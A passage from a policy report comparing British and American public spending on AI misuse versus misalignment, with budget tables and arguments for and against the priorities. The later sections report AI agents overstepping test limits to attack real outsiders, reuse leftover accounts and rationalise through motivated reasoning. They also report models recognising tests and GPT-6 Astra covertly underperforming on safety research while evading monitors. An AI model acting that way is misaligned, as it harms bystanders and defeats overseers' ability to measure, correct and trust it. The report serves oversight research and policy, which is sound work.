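- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences

The biosecurity and cyber items total £295 million, more than three times as much as Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project combined. The institute's £120 million can fund work on either misuse or misalignment, and none of the four items is for alignment alone.

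This is the clearest sign in the British figures that misuse took priority over misalignment, though the comparison overstates the difference. A laboratory that detects dangerous pathogens helps against natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and better cyber defences would also help against a misaligned model that hacks. Building laboratories and protecting infrastructure also costs more than paying mathematicians.

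The companies' contributions were uneven too. OpenAI and Anthropic promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value, but the pledge was still far larger than OpenAI's £5.6 million for alignment.

### The American institute's small budget

Congress first funded the US institute in 2024, with "up to $10 million". Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer announces first of its kind funding* called the money a down payment. The amount had hardly changed by the 2026 financial year, when Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which $10 million was for CAISI. These figures come from *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more.

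CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology, spread over 2025 and 2026. IFP, a Washington think tank, therefore puts CAISI's operating budget at about $15 million a year. The UK institute's £66 million is worth roughly $88 million, almost six times as much. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending.

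The loan's stated purposes included evaluating "dual-use capabilities," which is mainly about misuse, and helping federal agencies adopt AI securely. Congress did not divide its own $10 million between misuse and misalignment.

IFP's estimates show what a small budget would squeeze out. It costed two versions of CAISI, based on the tasks in the AI Action Plan:

| | Limited version | Equipped version |
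|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $26 million | $84 million |
| Tests of new models | Core tests for CBRN and cyber risks, backdoors and Chinese propaganda | A wider range of tests, run more often |
| Work with DARPA on subjects such as interpretability and control | No capacity | A small team |
| Adding AI to standards for incident response | No capacity | Included |

Under the limited version, CAISI would keep its weapons and cyber tests and give up its part in misalignment research. These assumptions come from a think tank, not an official plan, but they are plausible. An agency that cannot afford all its tasks usually starts with those its department named first, which for CAISI were cyber and weapons risks.

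President Trump requested $27 million in his 2027 budget, which was close to the limited version. Of this, $16 million was to expand rapid testing, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. In June 2026 a House committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorising money only permits Congress to provide it later. Legislators were still negotiating the 2027 budget in November, and temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

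### An American programme that excluded adversaries

The United States had already paid for research on unintended behaviour. In February 2023, eight months before President Biden's executive order, the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited universities to apply for $20 million in safety grants. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists "competently achieving unintended objectives", a good short description of misalignment, among the behaviours that developers must prevent. It also mentions methods for interpreting a model's internal logic to find unexpected behaviour. Research on protecting systems against adversaries was "not in scope".

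This is strong evidence that American officials weren't thinking only about malicious users. But Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, so the public share of the money was probably no more than $15 million.

The projects NSF chose were also less relevant to misalignment than its invitation suggests. It announced 11, worth $10.9 million. Judging by the summaries NSF published, five were about robots, vehicles, power systems or other autonomous machines. Researchers at the University of Virginia, for example, planned to generate rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software might fail, then improve the software. Only two were clearly about generative AI. A Harvard team planned to develop mathematical assurances that systems such as ChatGPT do not stray from their intended behaviour, and a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois planned to check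 the safety of AI systems that generate sequences.

The entry conditions may explain this. Every proposal had to define precisely what "safe" meant for the system and include a way to establish how safe it was. An engineer can do this for a car that must keep its distance from other vehicles, but it is much harder for a language model that must not deceive anyone. The counting rule is based on what funders asked for, so it counts the whole programme as misalignment work, which overstates how much of it addressed misalignment.

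### AI Forge

In July 2025, the AI Action Plan called for research on interpretability, control and robustness. About 11 months later, DARPA and NSF, working with CAISI, announced a programme for this research called AI Forge. NSF said that experts from government and industry had agreed on 15 research challenges. Under the heading of control, the programme seeks evidence that today's models behave within set limits, and the groundwork for "meaningful human control over future, more capable AI systems". The plan had not defined control, but this wording makes clear that the programme covers misalignment.

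The announcement gave no total budget. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, from the company that runs the programme's website, puts the limit for each project in the first cycle at $1.5 million, and projects last 12 months. One project for each challenge would therefore cost up to

15 × $1.5 million = $22.5 million

In August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Universities were interested, since DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information. But each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, and the proposal's leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents. These rules are more restrictive than those of the British fund, which had applicants from 42 countries.

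The table lists the main published sums. "Both" means the money could fund work on misuse or misalignment and the announcements give no breakdown between the two.

| Year | Funder | Sum | Purpose | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK government | £100 million | Frontier AI Taskforce | Both |
| 2023 | NSF and Open Philanthropy | $20 million | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Misalignment, with much work on other failures |
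| 2024 | ARIA | £59 million | Safeguarded AI | Misalignment and ordinary faults |
| 2024 | US Congress | Up to $10 million | Founding the US institute | Both |
| 2025 | UK government | £5 million | Challenge Fund | Mainly misuse and failures of critical systems |
| 2025 | UK government | £240 million | UK institute, over several years | Both |
| 2025 to 2026 | US technology fund | $10 million (loan) | Evaluations and secure adoption of AI | Mainly misuse |
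| 2025 to 2026 | Public bodies, companies and charities | £27 million | Alignment Project | Misalignment |
| 2026 | US Congress | $10 million | CAISI | Both |
| 2026 | DARPA and NSF | Up to $1.5 million per project | AI Forge | Mostly misalignment |
| 2026 | UK government | £165 million | Biosecurity | Misuse and natural disease |
| 2026 | UK government | £130 million | Cyber defence | Mainly misuse |
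| 2026 | UK government | £120 million | UK institute, additional money | Both |

### Too little money or too few researchers

Governments might have spent little on alignment because few people could do the research. The Alignment Project's first round offers some evidence on this, since the institute turned away more than 90% of applicants.

That does not mean it could have spent ten times as much. Officials had invited people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject, so many of the proposals may have been weak. The institute shortlisted only about one in eight. Funding all 101 shortlisted projects at the average grant would have cost about £45 million, £18 million more than the fund had. To spend more than that, the institute would have had to support proposals its staff had rejected.

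By this rough measure, good proposals in 2025 could have used perhaps two-thirds more money. The number of good proposals also depends on the funding available, because academics choose their subjects partly by what they can get funded. A fund with only one round gives them little reason to change direction.

Federal pay also makes it hard to hire AI experts. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 for CAISI's technical staff, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and noted that senior researchers would have to earn more. But the pay scale makes it harder to hire experts on both misuse and misalignment, so it cannot explain why an agency would favour one over the other.

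### Five possible gaps

American officials asked for interpretability research in 2023, but none of the summaries of NSF's first 11 projects mentions it. President Biden's 2024 memorandum listed it as an option but provided no money. AI Forge is therefore the first American programme in the table to make interpretability one of its main subjects, and it started late. Britain's Alignment Project has covered the subject since 2025.

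Universities' lack of resources explains this gap better than a focus on misuse does, because the NSF programme had ruled out work on adversaries. Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, pointed out that the leading companies have the powerful models and the computing power, while universities do the fundamental research. Work that needs both is hard to do in either place. AI Forge and the Alignment Project both offer researchers computing resources, which ordinary grants often do not cover.

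**Oversight of systems more capable than people.** A person who cannot do a task may also be unable to tell whether an AI system has done it honestly. Britain pays for research on this problem through the institute's own work on debate. LawZero's grant also addresses it, and AI Forge includes it under control. None of the announcements gives a separate amount for it.

Public funding for this problem came late. Until 2024, outside researchers depended heavily on charities and on companies that needed the answers for their own products. Governments may have thought the companies would take care of it. Geoffrey Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, disagreed when the Alignment Project began, calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

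The UK institute has tested models' propensities, meaning what they do unprompted, since 2025, but nobody outside it can say what the work costs. In the United States, public money seems to have left such tests out. Neither the budget request for CAISI's expansion nor IFP's costings mentions them. The closest item is the search for backdoors in foreign models.

Framing best explains the lack of propensity tests. Even the $84 million version of CAISI would not clearly include them, because IFP worked from the tasks the administration had set, which concentrate on adversaries and dangerous capabilities. More money would buy more tests of the same kind unless somebody changed those tasks. A lack of researchers can't explain the gap, since the UK institute found people to run propensity tests.

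**Theory of alignment** is the best funded of the five, at least in Britain. Safeguarded AI and the Alignment Project both pay for mathematical work, and the Alignment Project's 60 projects also include learning theory and economics. Two of that fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, specifically support its search for provable guarantees. Theory is a smaller part of the American programmes in the table. The clearest American example is Harvard's project on generative AI, one of 11 projects NSF chose to share $10.9 million.

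British theoretical research benefited from having several sponsors. ARIA has wide freedom to choose its own programmes, so it could fund research on misalignment without waiting for ministers to talk about it. NSF also acted without a political signal, inviting safety proposals more than two years before the AI Action Plan. AI Forge, which followed the plan, ties its research to national security.

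**Emergency plans for loss of control.** None of the programmes in the table calls for a plan for how officials would respond if a model escaped its developer's control, including who could order a data centre to shut down. The AI Action Plan proposed including AI in incident-response standards, but IFP thought a limited CAISI could not afford the work. Joe O'Brien's proposal for a reserve of cleared experts would need its own budget.

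Governments could be paying for such plans from general civil emergency budgets, which would not appear in a research call, so this gap is uncertain. If the plans do not exist, a shortage of money or scientists would be a poor excuse, because writing and rehearsing a plan costs far less than building a laboratory and mostly needs people who already manage emergencies. Companies cannot fill the gap because they have no authority over one another's data centres. The most likely cause would be that officials did not consider loss of control an emergency worth preparing for.

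## Why governments put misuse first, and whether the reasons hold

Neither the US nor the UK government published a full argument for putting misuse ahead of misalignment. Officials gave their reasons piecemeal, in founding papers, test plans and speeches. Five reasons explain most of what the two governments did, and if any one of them is wrong, the others can still hold.

### Misuse had better evidence in 2023

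When the UK government founded its institute in November 2023, it stated as fact that "AI can be misused" and gave disinformation, cyber-attacks and chemical weapons as examples. It presented the danger that humanity could lose control of advanced systems as an opinion, writing that "some experts are concerned" about it.

The evidence only partly supported putting misuse first. Fraudsters and propagandists were already using AI-generated text, images and voices, but governments built their tests around weapons and serious cyber-attacks, where the evidence was much thinner. That same month, Paul Scharre of CNAS described all three dangers in President Biden's order as somewhat speculative. The British government had just shown delegates at Bletchley a model that traded on inside information and lied about it, though nobody had told it to. If officials had ranked dangers by evidence alone,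 they would have put online fraud first, with biological attacks not far above loss of control.

Officials could reply that misuse required fewer new assumptions. Some people do want to kill large numbers of strangers, as a cult showed in 1995 when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. An analyst of misuse only had to ask how much a model would help the next such group, while an analyst of misalignment had to argue both that a model would act against its developers' wishes and that it could do serious damage.

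This was a good reply in 2023, but it holds only while misaligned behaviour outside the laboratory remains hypothetical. Governments therefore needed to recheck it as models improved.

### Only governments know the secrets

The British founding paper argued that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because such tests need very sensitive knowledge. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. A company, university or charity can ask a model how to build one, but it can't check the answers, because the correct ones are classified. It makes sense for a government with few AI experts to assign them work that nobody else can do.

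The argument is weaker for biology and weaker still for hacking. The UK institute's first published cyber tests included puzzles written for school and university students. Companies also buy cyber tests from private firms. All four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records happened during evaluations built by one outside partner.

The founding paper also gave a reason for public testing unrelated to secrets, which was that most tests took place inside the companies and outsiders could not verify the results. This problem applies to misalignment at least as much as to misuse, since a company has little reason to disclose that its model deceives people.

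One answer is that independent groups can test for misalignment without a government's help. In early 2026 the evaluation group METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned agents inside AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants.

But such groups depend on the companies' permission. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's own assessment of misalignment risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal report, and that Anthropic could redact any part of their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, Anthropic could have blocked publication if it had disliked the review. A government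 can give its testers a legal right of access, as the EU has done for its AI Office.

Secrecy therefore explains why governments had to take on weapons tests, but not why they would leave misalignment to groups with weaker powers than their own.

### Capabilities are easier to measure

Tests for misalignment have to establish whether models "actually will misbehave when they have opportunities to do so". The AI Security Institute called this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what models can do. One success proves that a model has a skill, but a model that rarely misbehaves can still behave well throughout a long series of tests.

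Anyone writing rules needs a threshold for when a duty applies, but there was no agreed test for whether a particular model was likely to deceive its developers.

However, the results of capability tests also depend on a model's propensities, or what it tends to do, because a model that holds back will seem less capable than it is. A government that can't measure propensities therefore can't fully trust its capability tests.

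In 2025, officials could fairly answer that the UK institute had checked its past tests for deliberate underperformance by models and found none. But the institute's tests of whether models refuse harmful requests also suggest that propensities can be measured. Some are easy to test, and governments started with those that concern misuse.

### The same defences against both dangers

If measures against misuse also limit the harm from misaligned models, a government that starts with misuse gets some protection against both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this argument by listing the security of model weights, which also protects them from theft, among the company's defences against misalignment.

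Weight security works against both because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, and that the company lets no more than one megabyte (10^6 bytes) per second leave the servers that hold them. Copying the weights out would take

10^12 / 10^6 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

A spy, a dishonest employee and a model trying to copy itself would all need days to finish the transfer. The company's staff could notice the traffic in that time and stop it.

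But a misaligned model can do harm without leaving the system it runs on. In UK AISI's July 2026 test, the agents reached outsiders through an internet connection that staff had deliberately opened. AISI found that none of them tried to break out of the secure environment, so protecting the weights would have made no difference.

Trained refusals protect much less against misalignment than against misuse. They help against a criminal because the model behaves as the developer intended and the criminal is trying to change that. But if training has failed to produce the intended behaviour, a refusal that depends on the same training may fail too.

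The UK institute saw this happen when it investigated the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They found that during a long task, Anthropic's Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack that it described, when asked separately, as harmful to a real person. The researchers suggest that the model's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

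Filters, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, fall somewhere in between. They can work even when the model does not behave as intended. Anthropic's filters would probably have blocked the incidents the company studied most closely if testers had not switched them off. A safeguard that protects the public after release may not protect anyone during testing, when the best-known cases of misalignment occurred.

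Customer checks do nothing about a model that acts unprompted. A government can therefore count on some protection against both misuse and misalignment from weight security, limits on network access and filters that stay switched on. It gets very little protection against misalignment from refusals and customer checks, which are a large part of what governments ask companies to provide under a misuse-centred policy.

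### Security survives elections

The last reason is political. Ministers of every party worry about weapons and hacking, so a testing body that works on them is more likely to survive a change of government. The United States provides some evidence for this. Tests for biological, chemical and cyber threats continued after the administration changed in January 2025, while system autonomy dropped out of the American centre's stated priorities.

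But writing a policy into law protected it better than labelling it a security measure. President Trump ended the reporting duties on misuse and misalignment together, whereas the EU had put its duties on systemic risk, which covered both, into a statute that no new leader could cancel by signing an order.

"Security" can also include preventing misalignment. The White House accord of September 2026 covers model alignment, and the UK institute has expanded its alignment research since it was renamed the AI Security Institute.

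Defenders of the strategy can answer that the accord came only after models had attacked real companies. In early 2025, a minister who warned about misaligned AI risked ridicule, and an institute that lost its budget couldn't test for anything. These risks justify wording press releases carefully, but not leaving misalignment out of the instructions to staff. British officials kept their public statements separate from those instructions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's public statement also set the centre's priorities, so leaving misalignment out of it had more effect.

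### Critics who think governments did too little

Many people who work on loss of control thought that governments had the order wrong, mainly because preventing misalignment needs more lead time. Police, customer checks and filters already exist, so a government can strengthen its defences against misuse fairly quickly. But nobody yet knows how to make sure that a very capable model has the intended goals. If finding out takes ten years, a government that waits for proof of danger before starting the research will get the answer ten years after it is needed.

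The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 called the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless, while those that wait may face a serious risk unprepared.

One objection is that this argument could justify spending on almost any imagined disaster, as long as the disaster was bad enough. Whether the objection holds depends on what the critics are asking for. Research grants need much less evidence than a halt to AI development, which would need very strong evidence because it would sacrifice so much if the danger turned out not to be real. British ministers could have doubled the Alignment Project's funding without noticeably reducing the far larger sums they announced for biosecurity and cyber defence in October 2026.

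### Critics who think the danger is speculative

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticise governments from the opposite position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

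Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and more research could show whether it is. They put it in the same group as the risk that a certain asteroid would hit the Earth in 2032. In early 2025 astronomers estimated the chance of that at about 2%, but the figure reflected gaps in their measurements, and further observations brought it down to almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nuclear war, by contrast, is a real risk.

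Their main reason for doubt is that organisations adopt technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. In earlier work, they examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They expect organisations to be just as cautious with AI agents, giving a system power over important tasks only after it has proved itself on minor ones. A system that pursued the wrong goals would fail on the minor tasks.

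They don't support the misuse-centred framing, though. They argue that a model usually lacks the information to determine what someone will do with its output. A person who asks for a persuasive email to a company's staff might be a marketer or a fraudster, and the text could be the same. Because the facts that distinguish the two are outside the model, the main defences should also be outside it, in email filters, web browsers and well-maintained software. If they are right, governments have paid too much attention to whether models refuse requests.

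The events of 2026 only partly supported the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor saw AI's risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". But the best-known attacks by misaligned models that year happened during development and testing, and they targeted people and companies that had not chosen to use the models. Testers had also given agents internet access without the long probation the essay expects.

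Their remedy, defences outside the model, held up better than their forecast. Such defences stopped the worst of the July attacks. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI credited good security practice, but warned that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

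### How the evidence of harm changed

The best before-and-after comparison is between the international reports of 2025 and 2026, because Bengio led both and they cover the same dangers. Both classify loss of control as a kind of malfunction, separate from malicious use. A summary of the later report by IISD, a research organisation, describes the same grouping.

| Danger | January 2025 | February 2026 |
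|---|---|---|
| Fraud and sexual imagery made without consent | Well established | Well established |
| Cyber-attacks | Evidence emerging | Criminals and state-linked attackers using AI in their operations |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Evidence emerging | Developers adding safeguards because tests could not rule out serious help to novices |
| Loss of control | Systems too weak to pose the risk, with experts divided on the next several years | Systems still too weak, but better at working alone and more likely to recognise tests |

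In January 2025 the experts placed AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in one broad group of risks for which evidence was starting to appear. By February 2026 the evidence for hacking was clearly stronger than for the other two, so the case for putting misuse first was stronger than when governments had originally relied on it.

This reason for putting misuse first weakened that summer. In the July test, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond what the agents were supposed to do. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind with instructions for reusing them. The faulty prompt does not fully explain these actions, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

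AISI wrote that it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

OpenAI, Meta and Google also disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without permission. Such incidents seem to have been rare. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan. It found the four incidents it already knew about and nothing else as serious.

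Misuse continued on a larger scale. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes two campaigns OpenAI shut down that autumn. The Russian group ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of its claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names.

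Misuse remains better evidenced than misalignment, both in number of cases and in damage done. AISI found no real-world harm from the July test, whereas fraud has had victims for years. But it is now harder to claim that misalignment outside the laboratory is only a theory. Järviniemi and colleagues showed that the behaviour was not a fluke of a single test, and their work also bears on whether anyone can measure it.

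### Measuring what models tend to do

The investigators started from the point in the worst run's record just before the attack. AI agents on long tasks periodically replace their notes with a summary. The investigators edited this summary to add facts, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and then let the model continue in a simulated environment. In separate trials, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

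With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. Even with 16 facts, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs. The instruction did far more to prevent attacks than the facts did, though three failures are still troubling.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument that Mythos 5 made about whether the maintainer was real, all of them favoring the conclusion that the maintainer was part of the exercise. The model treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a staged target, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes took the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model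 finish its task.

The team then placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
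| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column comes from the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. It matters most for GPT-5.5, which scored zero, the same as Opus 5.5. GPT-5.5 stopped mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier.

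This does measure propensity, and the scores differ sharply between models. However, the low scores do not prove better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so far more often. The investigators could not tell whether those later models had better tendencies or had recognised the test.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model recognises a fraction *a* of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it misbehaves at a rate *r* in the remaining tests, the testers will observe

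observed rate = *r* × (1 − *a*)

If the observed rate is 1% and *a* is 95%, *r* is 0.01 / 0.05, or 20%. The testers would report a 1% failure rate for a model that misbehaves 20% of the time when it believes the situation is real.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated. The model may have attacked more freely because it treated the attacks as harmless.

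Monitoring models in real use can catch some of what tests miss. Anthropic reviewed the alignment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, for 24 hours before allowing wider internal use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring.

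But monitoring can also fail. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

METR's review shows how much the case for safety still depends on the models' limited capabilities. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August. Jurkovic and colleagues thought that "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They judged Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Capability tests are therefore still the firmest evidence available, as officials assumed in 2023, but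 they will become less reassuring as models grow stronger.

Safeguards against misuse turned out to be hard to check as well. According to the same blog post, Anthropic went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its filters for chemical and biological risks.

A simpler kind of test may avoid some of these problems. In April 2026 Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for models that would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case among four models, though they too had to allow for models recognising the tests. In November, OpenAI found something close to it in GPT-6 Astra. Its staff had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes how researchers then gave the model matched coding tasks under two descriptions:

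- When they presented the work as research on making models more capable, it completed about 16% of the graded items.
- When they presented the work as safety research, it completed about 10%.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. GPT-6 Astra's drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI accepts that the model would arguably have been right to refuse some of the tasks openly, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. Instead, it did worse without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, but the researchers did not find the exact cause.

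The finding undermines the idea that governments can measure capabilities first and leave propensities for later. A tester who had run only the safety version would have recorded 10% as the limit of the model's ability. But the experiment also gives regulators a measure of propensity simple enough to put in a rule, which they lacked in 2023. They could require developers to run matched tasks and explain any gap above a set size, without first determining the model's goals. A small gap would not show that a model was safe in other respects, and a model that recognised the comparison could make its results match.
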